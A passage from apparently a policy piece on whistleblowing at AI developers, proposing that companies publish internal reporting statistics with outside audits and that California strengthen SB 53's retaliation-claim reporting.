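Companies could publish figures on their internal reporting. None of the six developers that AIWI assessed disclosed the outcomes of its internal reports, whereas 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published some statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI suggests including the share of employees who left after making a report, how satisfied those who reported were with the process, and how many staff know and trust it. Companies will be tempted to withhold embarrassing numbers, so a legislature should make publishing the basic ones mandatory and have an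 outside auditor check them.

California could improve its figures without waiting for Congress. SB 53 leaves the attorney general free to include response times and outcomes in the first annual report. The legislature could also require anyone who files a retaliation claim under the act to send the attorney general a copy of the complaint and, later, of the judgment or the main terms of the settlement, so that these claims can be counted.
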